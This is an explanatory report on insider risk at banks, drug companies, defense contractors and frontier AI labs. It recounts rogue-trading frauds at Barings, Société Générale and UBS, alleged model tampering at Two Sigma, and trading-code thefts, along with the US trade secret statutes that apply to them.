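# Insider risk in finance, pharmaceuticals, defense contracting and frontier AI

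## What do banks, drug companies, defense contractors and AI labs guard from their own staff?

Insider risk is the danger that people inside an organization will use their access to harm it. An *insider* is anyone, including a contractor, whom the organization has given access to its premises, systems or information. A bank's honest traders are insiders, just like a trader who hides losses, and the bank has to plan for what any of them could do.

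Official definitions of "insider" adopted this neutral sense fairly recently. Until May 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) reserved the word for people who exploit their access or intend to. It removed the requirement of malice because careless staff can also do harm. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has a similar definition and includes vendors, custodians and repair staff with a badge. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) go further in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, where they argue that AI models working inside government agencies should count as insiders. That problem is separate from human insider risk, and CISA's updated insider threat guide does not cover it, as SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes.

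Banks and trading firms, drug companies, defense contractors and frontier AI labs (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) all hand employees secrets or powers worth a great deal to someone else. A sector's *insider risk profile* is its set of answers to five questions:

1. What can an insider take or do?
2. Who is in a position to do it?
3. Through what access?
4. For whose benefit?
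5. At what loss?

Most of these are standard questions for a security team. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), of the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, tell firms to list their critical assets and record who has access to each, what kind of access they have, and what its loss or replacement would cost. They don't include who would gain. The beneficiary matters here because US law uses it to distinguish between two crimes, and because it affects how capable the insider is likely to be. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, judge that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, have the most potential for harm.

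Such recruits may not have been spies when they joined. Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders turn after joining. In a British study that NPSA quotes, 76% of insider cases were self-initiated and 6% involved deliberate infiltration.

### Four kinds of harm

*Misuse of a position* means using the powers of a job against the employer, which does not require taking anything out of the organization. In banking, its most notorious form is rogue trading, in which an employee trades beyond the limits the employer set, usually hiding the trades with false records.

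In *theft for a rival or a new venture*, the insider copies information or takes a sample, then brings it to a competitor or uses it to found a company. *Espionage for a state* can look identical from inside the firm, since the insider may copy the same files in the same way, and only the recipient differs. *Sabotage or tampering* covers deliberate damage, such as deleting data, and quieter changes that make a product or system fail later.

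A single case can combine sabotage and fraud. *Spotlight on Insider Fraud in the Financial Services Industry* (Miller, 2021) describes a systems administrator at a financial firm who had complained about a halved bonus. The administrator planted a destructive program on some 2,000 servers at headquarters and 370 in branch offices, then, before it was due to go off, bought options that would pay out if the company's shares fell. The shares held up, but the firm lost more than $3 million, and the administrator went to prison for over seven years.

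CERT's list of insider scenarios also includes accidents and workplace violence. They matter to any security department, but they have little to do with how a bank's secrets differ from a drug company's.

### What each sector guards

Banks and trading firms restrict who has trading authority, the permission to commit the firm's money. They also keep secret their trading code, the software that determines what to buy and sell, at what price and when. A bank can end a trader's authority in an afternoon, but anyone who has a copy of the code can keep using it.

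Most known insider cases in finance involve misuse of a position. In CERT's collection of insider incidents, according to Miller, fraud at financial firms makes up 26% of all victim records, and every other type of case in finance and insurance makes up 2%. Few of these frauds are rogue trading. Across the collection's fraud cases in all sectors, 77% of the culprits held non-technical jobs such as teller, bookkeeper or clerk. Frauds by non-managers cost about $2.8 million on average, but the median was $172,000, so a few very large cases must account for most of the money.

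Drug companies guard compounds, cell lines and manufacturing processes. A compound is a molecule that might become a medicine. A cell line is a stock of living cells, descended from one source, that a company can grow in tanks to produce a biological drug; one vial is enough to start a new stock. The manufacturing process is the method for making the drug reliably and in quantity. Patents eventually protect much of this, but virtually every patent was a trade secret first, according to Searle and Vivian's *Surprisingly Small* (2021), and until then a company has little except secrecy to rely on. The typical known case is theft for a rival or a new venture. Yuan Li, for instance, downloaded information on secret compounds while working for Sanofi and tried to sell the compounds through the US branch of a Chinese chemical company. Li pleaded guilty and received 18 months in prison, according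 to Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2012).

Defense contractors guard weapon designs and classified data. A *cleared contractor* is a private company that the US government allows to hold classified information, and its employees need their own security clearances to handle it. The company often does not own the secrets it guards. When an engineer sells the design of a radar or a submarine part, most of the loss falls on the armed forces that depend on it. The natural buyer is a foreign government, so the characteristic harm in this sector is espionage for a state.

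Frontier AI labs guard three things that are easy to confuse:

- *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever has them and suitable computers can run the model.
- An *algorithmic secret* is an unpublished idea or method for training or running models, often small enough to remember.
- Training code is the software that carries out the training. It puts many algorithmic secrets into practice, in a form that someone can copy.

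The nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) calls the weights the crown jewels of an AI company because they combine the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that went into them. A rival would need all three to reproduce a model from scratch. A thief with the weights needs only computers to run the model on and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, which might be possible to infer from the weights. The architecture is also harder to protect than the weights, because it is far less information, an engineer can memorize it, and many more people need to know it to do their work. RAND concentrates on weights partly because protecting them looks more tractable. The emphasis on weights in discussions of AI security therefore doesn't mean that ideas have been found to matter less.

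In most of the few public cases at AI companies, an employee was accused of taking trade secrets, or found by a court to have taken them, for a rival or a new venture, sometimes with a suspected link to a foreign state. The main kind of harm at drug companies, defense contractors and AI labs is inferred from known cases rather than statistics, because CERT's breakdown by industry has categories for manufacturing and health care but none for these three.

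| Sector | What can an insider take or do? | Who? | Through what access? | For whose benefit? | At what loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and trading firms | Make unauthorized trades; commit fraud; copy trading code | Traders, clerks, managers, programmers | Trading authority, payment and accounting systems, code stores | Mostly the insider; for code, a rival or new firm | Trading losses, stolen money, a lost edge in the market |
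| Drug companies | Copy compound data and processes; remove cell lines; tamper with products | Research scientists, process engineers | Laboratories, samples, research databases | A rival or new venture, at times a foreign state | The head start that years of research bought; harm to patients from tampering |
| Defense contractors | Copy weapon designs and classified data | Cleared engineers, analysts, system administrators | Classified networks, documents, test sites | Mostly a foreign government | Military advantage, which the public loses along with the company |
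| Frontier AI labs | Copy weights or training code; carry off algorithmic secrets; tamper with models | Researchers, engineers, infrastructure staff | Computing clusters, code stores, internal discussion | A rival lab or new venture, potentially a foreign state | The lead over rivals; control over how others use the model |

The last column is the hardest to fill with numbers. Prosecutors said in 2018 that the theft of wind-turbine technology from the American company AMSC had cost its shareholders more than $1 billion. Searle and Vivian looked for such damage more systematically, checking whether victims' share prices moved abnormally when thefts became public in 103 federal trade secret cases involving publicly listed victims. On average, they found no statistically significant effect. Prices did fall significantly at firms that spend heavily on research, as drug companies and AI labs do,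 but this result comes from a simple split of a small sample. Share prices also react only to thefts that investors hear about.

### The two statutes

Most prosecutions and many lawsuits over stolen company secrets are brought under one chapter of federal law, which Congress created with the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and extended with the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016.

Both depend on the idea of a *trade secret*, which is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The U.S. Code (2021) requires both the value and the precautions, so a company that leaves valuable research unprotected may have no trade secret to defend. Facts that an employee has memorized can qualify if they meet the same test, according to *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that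 covers California. The law can therefore protect an algorithmic secret even when no file is transferred. Trade secrets do not include an employee's personal skills, though at an AI lab the two can be very hard to tell apart.

The Economic Espionage Act contains two offenses (WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, publishes the current text). *Economic espionage*, in section 1831, is taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. *Theft of trade secrets*, in section 1832, is the commercial crime and carries up to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the defendant intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. Both sections cover unauthorized copying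 and downloading as well as physical removal, and punish attempts and conspiracies.

The commercial offense once covered only secrets in products that a company made for or placed in commerce. In December 2012 Congress widened it to cover products and services that a company *uses* in commerce. The change matters for trading code and unreleased AI models, which their owners may run for years without selling.

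Stealing trade secrets for a foreign buyer is not necessarily economic espionage. The original text of the Economic Espionage Act defines a foreign instrumentality as a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates, which excludes ordinary foreign competitors. This distinction mattered in the case of Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer who sought work with a company in China while on medical leave, then copied thousands of confidential documents on returning to Motorola. Officers stopped Jin at a Chicago airport with the material. The judge convicted Jin on three counts of theft of trade secrets, acquitted Jin of economic espionage, and imposed a four-year prison sentence.

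The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court without waiting for a prosecutor. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order the seizure of property to stop a secret from spreading before the other side has had a hearing, which must normally follow within seven days. The act also makes employees immune from liability under trade secret law if they confidentially reveal a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Employers must tell staff about this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from anyone they failed to tell.

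Spying at defense contractors often falls under statutes other than trade secret law, such as the Espionage Act of 1917 and export-control law, so counts of trade secret prosecutions are a poor measure of it.

### Limits of the evidence

Nearly all public information about insiders comes from cases where the insider was caught and the firm chose to report it. CERT's collection of more than 3,000 incidents contains only publicly disclosed cases that ended in a conviction or a finding of liability. Searle and Vivian searched every federal district court and found 214 criminal trade secret cases between 1996 and 2020, or about nine a year.

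A theft is included in that number only if the firm notices it, the firm calls the FBI and a prosecutor takes the case. Passman (2014), testifying to the US Senate, said that many companies keep poor track of their trade secrets and often do not know when someone has stolen one. Searle and Vivian list reasons not to call the FBI, including embarrassment, lost goodwill, business diplomacy and the chance that a trial will expose more of the secret. Bloomberg Law's study found that fewer than 45% of federal districts had ever brought such a case by 2012, and that internal guidelines often discouraged prosecution where the victim could sue instead, as a trade secret owner almost always can.

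The gaps are unlikely to be random. A trader's hidden losses leave money missing from the accounts, and audits uncovered more of the frauds in Miller's data than any other method. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so some of the thirteen-to-one ratio in finance may reflect how much easier missing money is to notice.

Prosecution counts probably understate state espionage the most. Bloomberg Law counted 124 prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act by September 2012, and only nine alleged a benefit to a foreign government. The study gives good reasons to think the true share is higher. State operatives are likely to be better at avoiding capture, and a foreign government's role is hard to prove. Prosecutors also gained little under the sentencing guidelines from bringing the harder charge, and investigators who uncovered a foreign link risked losing the case to counterintelligence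 colleagues.

The same study found that more than 90% of defendants were insiders, meaning employees of the victim or of its vendors and contractors. This shows that insiders matter, but not what share of all theft they commit, because a hacker working from abroad is much less likely to end up in an American court. There is even less evidence about AI labs, because the companies are young and a researcher who quits with a training method in their head may leave no trace for the former employer to find.

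## How did rogue traders get past their banks' controls?

A rogue trader has to keep the size of a bet, and how much money it is making or losing, out of the bank's records. Banks make this difficult through *segregation of duties*, which means dividing a task so that no one person can both carry it out and record or approve it. The *front office* makes trades, and the *back office* records them, confirms them with the other side and settles the payments. Many banks also have a *middle office*, which checks each trader's profits and risks.

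Nick Leeson got past Barings' controls by running both the front and the back office of a subsidiary. Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale and Kweku Adoboli at UBS had only front-office jobs, but colleagues in other parts of their banks kept accepting their explanations.

### Barings

Barings was a London merchant bank with a history of more than 230 years. In 1992 Leeson became general manager and head trader of its futures subsidiary in Singapore. A *future* is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, so a trader who buys futures on a share index gains if the index rises and loses if it falls. Barings authorized Leeson to trade them actively only as *arbitrage*, which meant buying futures on the Singapore exchange while selling the same ones in Osaka, or the reverse, to profit from small differences in price. Gains on one side nearly cancel losses on the other,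 so managers regarded the business as low-risk.

Leeson in fact made one-way bets for two and a half years, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarizes the official British inquiry. By early 1995 he had bet that Japanese shares would rise, Japanese government bonds would fall, and the share market would stay calm.

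Leeson kept the losses in an account numbered 88888 and left it out of his reports to London. He also had to hide the balance whenever the subsidiary closed its books. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand* (2003), a summary of a later case against the bank's auditors, describes false entries that canceled out the balance at the end of most months and disappeared the next day. An independent back office could have questioned those entries, but the one in Singapore reported to Leeson.

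The hidden loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million a year later, according to the finance minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1995). Barings had about £350 million in capital and might have survived a loss of that size. But the Japanese market fell sharply in early 1995, and by February 27 the loss had reached £827 million. Closing the remaining positions raised the loss to £927 million, and a quarter of the gross losses came on a single day.

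Managers in London had several reasons to look more closely at Leeson's trading. Internal auditors recommended in 1994 that he give up the back office, but Barings did not act on the recommendation. London also supplied most of the cash that covered his losses. Managers there seem to have believed they were lending it to clients, even though the loans apparently came to more than £300 million against only £31 million of collateral, and nobody compared the requests for cash with known trades. At one point Leeson's supposedly low-risk arbitrage brought in more than 60% of the revenue from the bank's derivatives business worldwide.

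Leeson's real job gave him some cover. Arbitrage between two exchanges requires very large positions and large deposits at both, so big trades and demands for cash did not look strange in themselves. But Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, who wrote the Singapore government's report, found that Barings' securities arm received details of the exchange's demands for cash every day, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. The Independent reported that they also noted that senior managers who had supposedly not known about account 88888 for three years found it within hours of Leeson's disappearance.

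The Dutch bank ING took over what was left of Barings. A Singapore court sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison, as Insterp's *Corporate Governance scandals* recounts.

### How a fictitious trade hides a real one

Kerviel and Adoboli had no back office to command. They offset their real trades with trades that did not exist.

Suppose a trader's *net position*, meaning purchases minus sales, may be at most €10 million. The trader buys 10,000 index futures worth €100,000 each, then records a sale of 9,950 of them to a buyer who does not exist.

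| | Real purchase | Fictitious sale | Total in the risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | +10,000 | −9,950 | +50 |
| Value | +€1,000 million | −€995 million | +€5 million |
| Result if the index falls 5% | −€50 million | +€49.75 million | −€0.25 million |

The bank has a billion euros exposed to the index, but its risk report shows a well-hedged trader using half the permitted limit. If the index falls, the false sale creates a false profit that hides nearly all of the loss. If the index rises, the same sale hides the gain. Hiding a gain can matter just as much to the trader, because the authorized job could never earn that much.

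Nobody is on the other side of the false sale, so the bank will discover the deception as soon as it asks the supposed buyer to confirm the trade. The trader has to remove each false trade before that happens and replace it with another for as long as the real position exists.

### Société Générale

Kerviel's job was to trade *turbo warrants*, contracts that let clients bet on a share or index and that end early if the price crosses a set barrier. The bank sold the warrants and bought or sold the underlying assets to offset its risk. In July 2007 Kerviel also began buying mispriced warrants from competitors and hedging them. His whole desk had a net limit of €125 million.

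His hidden positions were hundreds of times larger, according to Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors. They started small in 2005. In 2007 he twice built up bets of around €30 billion that share indexes would fall, and made about €1.5 billion. Between January 2 and 18, 2008, he bet €49 billion that the indexes would rise.

The inspectors found 947 fictitious trades that offset real positions, as in the example above, and another 115 meant to hide profits Kerviel had already made. In one pair, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the solar company SolarWorld at €63 and selling the same number at €53. This left him with no position in the shares but a fictitious loss of €22.7 million to offset real profits. He also altered valuations directly at least nine times, using a software function that was meant for trading assistants but was also open to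 traders.

Kerviel favored trades that the bank confirmed late or not at all, and canceled them before anyone checked them. He varied the type of trade so that he rarely faced the same checker twice. When someone asked, he lied, and seven times he backed up the lie with a forged email.

The inspectors identified 39 alerts that were directly linked to the fraud and could have exposed it if someone had pursued them. Staff had mostly followed their procedures, but according to PwC (2008), the accounting firm that advised a committee of the bank's directors, they confused resolving a discrepancy with checking that the explanation for it was true. Kerviel could remove a discrepancy by canceling the trade that had caused it, and administrators then considered the problem solved.

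Supervision was even weaker. Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and the desk had no direct manager until April. In March, Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main trading book, and by the end of that month his hidden position was €5.5 billion. The new manager, who had no trading experience, checked that the desk's net position stayed under €125 million, but Kerviel's false trades were already keeping that figure low.

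Other signs did not depend on the false records:

- Kerviel declared earnings of €43 million for 2007, six times his 2006 figure and 59% of the desk's total. He attributed €25 million of it to trading competitors' warrants, which the inspectors worked out had earned about €3 million.
- In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank with questions about his trading. One concerned the purchase of 6,000 contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours.
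- He avoided taking vacation. A senior manager raised this with him four times and accepted his explanations, which repeatedly referred to his father's death.

The fraud came to light partly by luck. In early January Kerviel changed the counterparty on eight fictitious trades from a company within the group to an outside broker, which made the bank appear to have an enormous credit risk with that broker. An alert appeared on January 7. The employee who handled it later admitted not understanding Kerviel's answer. Kerviel canceled the trades, and by January 10 the alert was closed.

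But a different team had already received a copy of the data to calculate how much capital regulators required the bank to hold. On January 15, the eight trades appeared again in that team's results. This time staff asked questions for days, and Kerviel claimed that the real counterparty was another firm. A manager proposed calling that firm on Saturday, January 19, and the call established that the trades were fictitious. The bank sold off the position from January 21 to 23 and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the 2007 profit.

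### What did Kerviel's superiors know?

Kerviel admitted the fictitious trades but insisted from the start that his superiors knew about his excesses. They denied this to investigators, according to Mediapart's *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate Kerviel affair*.

The bank's inspectors concluded that neither Kerviel's superiors nor his fellow traders knew the size of his positions or how he hid them. But they found that his first manager had tolerated smaller unauthorized bets within the trading day and had exchanged emails with him about them from November 2004. The bank was investigating itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome, and its inspectors could not question that manager, who had left. Kerviel's claim that his managers knew is therefore true of the smaller bets but unproven for the positions worth billions.

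The inspectors were more suspicious of a middle-office assistant who had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. On December 31, 2007, the assistant emailed Kerviel a figure within about €23 million of his hidden profit. The bank left the question of complicity to the courts, and only Kerviel stood trial.

In 2010 a Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data into a computer system. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. An appeal court upheld the conviction, sentence and damages in 2012. In 2014 the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, upheld the prison sentence but struck down the damages because the lower court had ignored the bank's own failings. In 2016 an appeal court in Versailles set the damages at €1 million. The courts never accepted that the bank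 had approved Kerviel's positions, but they eventually held it largely responsible for the size of the loss.

### What the bank changed

Société Générale's reforms targeted the weaknesses that the false trades had exploited, including the habit of looking only at net positions. A *gross* position adds purchases and sales together instead of subtracting one from the other, so a fictitious sale makes it larger. In the example above, the net position is €5 million and the gross position is €1,995 million. A trader who has to stay within limits on both can't hide a large bet behind an equally large false one.

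The bank also began to confirm trades between its own units, check that trades with a delayed start were genuine, and review cancellations and changes. It set out to stop traders from writing to middle-office systems and drew up rules for passing alerts to managers. The new controls were meant to involve the trader's and the checker's supervisors automatically, so that a junior employee would not have to decide alone whether to challenge a trader who made the firm millions.

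Mandatory leave is the simplest of these controls. A trader who has to keep replacing false trades can't easily stop for two weeks, and whoever covers for them may receive a question that the trader would have deflected. This only works if the leave is unbroken and long enough. PwC found that the bank was monitoring for ten consecutive days of leave in most places but only five in Asia, and recommended ten there too for staff in high-risk jobs.

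By the end of April 2008, the gross limits were working in the fixed-income division, but technical problems had delayed them in equities, where Kerviel had worked. The leave rule needed little new technology, but many of the other measures needed better software and more people. Nearly 200 people were working on the program, which was expected to cost more than €100 million over two years, according to Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008).

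### UBS

In July 2008, UBS's risk staff reviewed whether a case like Kerviel's could happen there. They found no weakness that a rogue trader could exploit systematically over a long period, but they found that reports on canceled trades were ineffective and that support staff were not challenging traders enough. They also suggested a separate review of the business in *exchange-traded funds* (ETFs), which trade on an exchange and usually track an index. In December 2010, a follow-up review concluded that new software and training had dealt with the weaknesses, and that the ETF review was unnecessary because auditors had recently covered that desk.

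Adoboli worked on that desk in London and had been concealing unauthorized trades since December 2008, according to the *Final Notice* (2012), in which the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, set out its case against UBS.

Adoboli's desk traded shares and index futures and could take some positions for the bank's own profit, up to $50 million net overnight and $100 million during the day. He took far larger positions in index futures. To make them look hedged, he entered fictitious trades, some of them futures trades with an unnamed "internal" counterparty and others ETF trades that would not settle for some time. He also delayed booking real trades. The front-office software accepted an internal trade without requiring the counterparty's name or creating a matching entry in the counterparty's records.

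The new supervisory software produced reports on late, canceled and amended trades for supervisors to approve. But after the desk moved to a new division in April 2011, its ETF reports kept going to its former supervisor. The report on futures did not work until August 26, and after that it went only to the desk's traders.

There were many other warnings. The desk earned $9 million in all of 2010, then $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second. It broke its risk limits four times between June 23 and July 15. On one of those occasions, the supervisor congratulated the desk on the day's profit but reminded it to ask permission first. In August, Adoboli asked the staff who verified profits to set aside $1.6 billion of gains and losses as booking errors or timing differences, and a junior controller agreed. A committee discussed a discrepancy of 209 million Swiss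 francs and decided that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared the discrepancy on August 31.

The back office detected some of the false trades, but its staff saw their job as helping traders clear discrepancies. Some middle-office employees also hoped to become traders, and the regulator thought this may have made them less willing to challenge traders. Adoboli's desk had always produced a lot of discrepancies, so a few more did not stand out.

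UBS discovered the trades on September 14, 2011, and police arrested Adoboli the same day. UBS lost $2.3 billion. A jury convicted him on two counts of fraud by abuse of position and acquitted him on four counts of false accounting. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2015) records that he received concurrent sentences of four and seven years. The FSA, the FCA's predecessor, fined UBS £29.7 million, and the bank clawed back or withheld more than £34 million in pay from employees involved in the failures.

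On paper, UBS had nearly every control that Société Générale had lacked, but it still relied on people to read the right reports and to distrust a colleague who was making money.

### Two Sigma

Changing a trading model can do similar harm without any fictitious trades. The investment firm Two Sigma manages more than $150 billion, largely with computer models that predict the prices of securities. The models' *parameters* are adjustable numbers that affect the predictions.

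According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the firm knew from 2019 that some employees had unrestricted access to the database of parameters. Staff warned senior managers about it. The firm did not restrict access until June 2022, after an employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models, and it then required a written request for changes. Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint* summarizes the SEC's case.

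By that time, the SEC alleges, one of the people who built the models had been changing them for months. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) identifies him as Jian Wu and alleges that he secretly manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly changed the parameters for *decorrelation*, which is how far a model's predictions should differ from those of the firm's other models. A new model is worth much less if it only repeats predictions that the firm already trades on. Wu allegedly weakened the setting so that his models imitated successful ones while appearing to contribute something new. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* reports that he is also accused of making more changes after the firm found out, to cover up what he had done.

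The written requests did not stop Wu. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* quotes the SEC's explanation that he knew they "would not be substantively reviewed or questioned". Kerviel's discrepancies got through for the same reason. In both cases, a second person checked only that the paperwork existed.

Federal prosecutors in New York and the SEC brought parallel criminal and civil cases against Wu in September 2025. Prosecutors say the changes helped him secure $23 million in pay in 2022 and contributed to $170 million in client losses, according to Hedgeweek's *Ex-Two Sigma quant charged with model manipulation in $170m fraud case* (2025). He could face up to 20 years in prison. He was a fugitive when he was charged, according to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), and the claims about his conduct remain allegations.

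Wu has denied responsibility. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports that in a December 2023 court filing he blamed any losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The SEC's case against Two Sigma, which ended in a $90 million penalty, supports his claim that the controls were weak, but it doesn't settle the charge that he deceived the firm to raise his pay.

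The Two Sigma case is the closest parallel in finance to tampering with an AI model. In both, someone with a legitimate reason to work on the model alters numbers that colleagues rarely inspect one by one. The effects may look like ordinary variation in the model's performance. Two Sigma could at least compare its predictions with trading results, whereas a hidden change to an AI model might affect only rare situations that nobody has tested.

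### How the concealment began

None of these losses, proven or alleged, required anyone to take anything out of the firm. Société Générale's inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had embezzled money, but he stood to gain a bonus. International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth* reports that he received €60,000 for 2006, asked for €600,000 for 2007 and got half. The British inquiry could not determine Leeson's motives, partly because he declined to cooperate, but it found that he was hiding losses almost as soon as he arrived in Singapore.

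Unauthorized trading started with small sums, so managers had a chance to intervene early. In July 2005 Kerviel's manager caught him holding an unauthorized overnight position of about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz. The manager reprimanded him informally but missed the fictitious trades Kerviel had begun using to hide the position.

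## How has trading code been taken from quantitative finance firms?

Quantitative trading firms write what they know about markets into software, which an employee can copy without removing the firm's own version. Most of the people caught taking code were programmers or analysts who were authorized to use it at work. They copied it and took it home, usually before leaving for another job.

### What a quantitative firm keeps secret

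Quantitative firms use computers to choose what to buy and sell. Many practice *high-frequency trading*, placing huge numbers of orders, each within a fraction of a second, to profit from brief price differences. Such a firm has signals that predict prices, code that turns the predictions into orders, and infrastructure that connects the system to the exchanges and keeps it fast.

Staff at the Chicago firm Citadel call the signals *alphas*. Walker's *Criminal Complaint* (2011), an FBI agent's affidavit, relays a Citadel manager's explanation that an alpha is an algorithm that predicts price movements from market data. Its output is a series of numbers called alpha data. Anyone who trades on the same predictions competes with Citadel for the same profits. The manager said that Citadel's strategies stay profitable for months or years with minor updates.

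Infrastructure may be the easiest part of a trading system to reuse elsewhere. One program at Goldman Sachs, the Order Book Builder, assembled the orders waiting on an exchange into a picture of the market that other programs could read. Its designer, Navin Kumar, spent 18 months to two years on it. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Aleynikov* (2018), Kumar testified that it did not depend on Goldman's other code, so another firm could easily use it. Even a start-up that rewrote every line could save time by looking up how a working system solved a problem.

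Alpha data is harder to reuse because it contains past predictions but not the program that makes new ones. However, the Citadel manager said that a competitor could use the data to work out the underlying signals.

Building a high-frequency trading system from scratch takes roughly $10 million and two years, according to court documents cited in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *U.S. v. Aleynikov* (2011). The two years may matter more to a start-up than the money.

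### Sergey Aleynikov and Goldman Sachs

Aleynikov joined Goldman in May 2007 as a programmer. He worked mainly on infrastructure but had access to all the source code for the firm's high-frequency trading system. By 2009 he was earning $400,000 a year, more than any other programmer in his group of 25.

That April he accepted a job at Teza Technologies, a Chicago start-up with no trading software, for $1.2 million a year. Its founder, who used to run high-frequency trading at Citadel, told new staff in late May that he expected a working system within six months.

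On June 5, 2009, his last day at Goldman, Aleynikov encrypted more than 500,000 lines of code and uploaded them to a server in Germany at about 5:20 p.m., just before his going-away party. The code included much of the infrastructure and some of the trading algorithms and exchange connections, according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). The two transfers Goldman later found totaled about 18 megabytes.

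Aleynikov deleted the record of the transfers from his computer, but Goldman's network had kept a backup. Security staff noticed the transfers in late June and found evidence in the backup of both the copying and the attempt to hide it. FBI agents arrested Aleynikov on July 3 at Newark airport as he returned from meetings at Teza in Chicago, where he had taken some of the code on a laptop and a flash drive.

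Aleynikov said he had wanted to collect open-source software, which anyone may use, and had taken more files than he intended. Some of the files were open source, but most were Goldman's. He also insisted that he had not shared Goldman's code with anyone, but Kumar later testified that software Aleynikov had put in Teza's online account repeated about a dozen of Kumar's design decisions. Teza's owner denied hiring Aleynikov in the hope of getting Goldman's code, but conceded that he had offered him by far the highest salary of any programmer there.

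### Is copied code a stolen good?

A federal jury convicted Aleynikov in December 2010 under the National Stolen Property Act and the Economic Espionage Act, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed both convictions in February 2012, one day after hearing his appeal.

The National Stolen Property Act makes it a crime to move stolen "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" worth at least $5,000 across state lines. The court held that goods must be physical things when the thief takes them. Aleynikov had uploaded the code without taking any physical object, and Goldman could still use its own copy. His flight to Chicago with the code on a laptop did not change the court's conclusion, because storing code on a physical object after taking it does not make the code a stolen good.

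The judges relied partly on *United States v. Bottone*, a 1966 case about photocopies of a drug company's manufacturing procedures. In that case, the same court ruled that the photocopies were stolen goods, but remarked that the law would presumably not apply to someone who memorized a secret formula and wrote it down after crossing the border.

The Economic Espionage Act charge failed for a different reason. The act's commercial offense did not yet cover products that a company only used itself, and Goldman never meant to sell or license its trading system because the system's profits depended on nobody else having it. The ruling therefore left some of the most closely held software with less protection than software made for sale. Judge Guido Calabresi agreed with the result but doubted that Congress had meant to exempt such behavior, and he hoped it would clarify the law. Congress widened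 the offense that December but did not change the law on stolen goods.

New York prosecutors had already charged Aleynikov again in September 2012, under a 1967 state law that bans making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material. The legislature passed the law in response to *Bottone*, so that prosecutors could charge someone who photographed a secret document and left the original in place. A jury convicted Aleynikov on one count in 2015, but the trial judge threw out the verdict because Aleynikov had never put the code on paper. An appeal court reinstated the verdict in 2017.

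The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, agreed in 2018. It reasoned that even if code itself is intangible, a copy on a hard drive takes up physical space. Aleynikov was sentenced to time served. He then argued that the state had punished him a second time for the same act, but the Appellate Division, First Department, rejected this in *People v Aleynikov* (2019). The federal ruling concerned the code as it left Goldman, whereas the state conviction concerned the copy in Germany.

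### Agrawal, Pu and Zhang

Eight days after Aleynikov's upload, Samarth Agrawal left Société Générale's New York office with a backpack full of printed code. The bank was then in the middle of its post-Kerviel reforms, which were aimed at false trades.

Agrawal had recently become the trader in charge of one of the bank's two automated systems for index arbitrage. On June 8, 2009, he told Tower Research Capital, a New York hedge fund, that he could help it build a very similar one. On June 12 a supervisor had a programmer give him the code for his system, and the programmer accidentally included the code for the other one. The bank's computers blocked copying to disks, but Agrawal printed more than a thousand pages the next day and hundreds more in August and September.

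Tower offered Agrawal more than $500,000 in salary and bonuses, plus 20% of the profits from a clone of his own system and 10% from a clone of a second system. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Agrawal* (2013) recounts that he accepted informally in August but stayed at his bank until November to learn more and collect a bonus. While on garden leave, a notice period in which the bank paid him to stay away from competitors, he gave Tower's programmers handwritten descriptions of the algorithm. FBI agents arrested him on the day he was due to start at Tower.

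The court upheld Agrawal's convictions under the same two laws that had failed against Aleynikov. On the stolen-goods charge, Agrawal's printed pages counted as goods because they were physical. Using paper therefore left him worse off, even though half a million lines of code are far more useful to a programmer in electronic form. On the Economic Espionage Act charge, prosecutors relied on a different product than in Aleynikov's case, the publicly traded securities that the code bought and sold.

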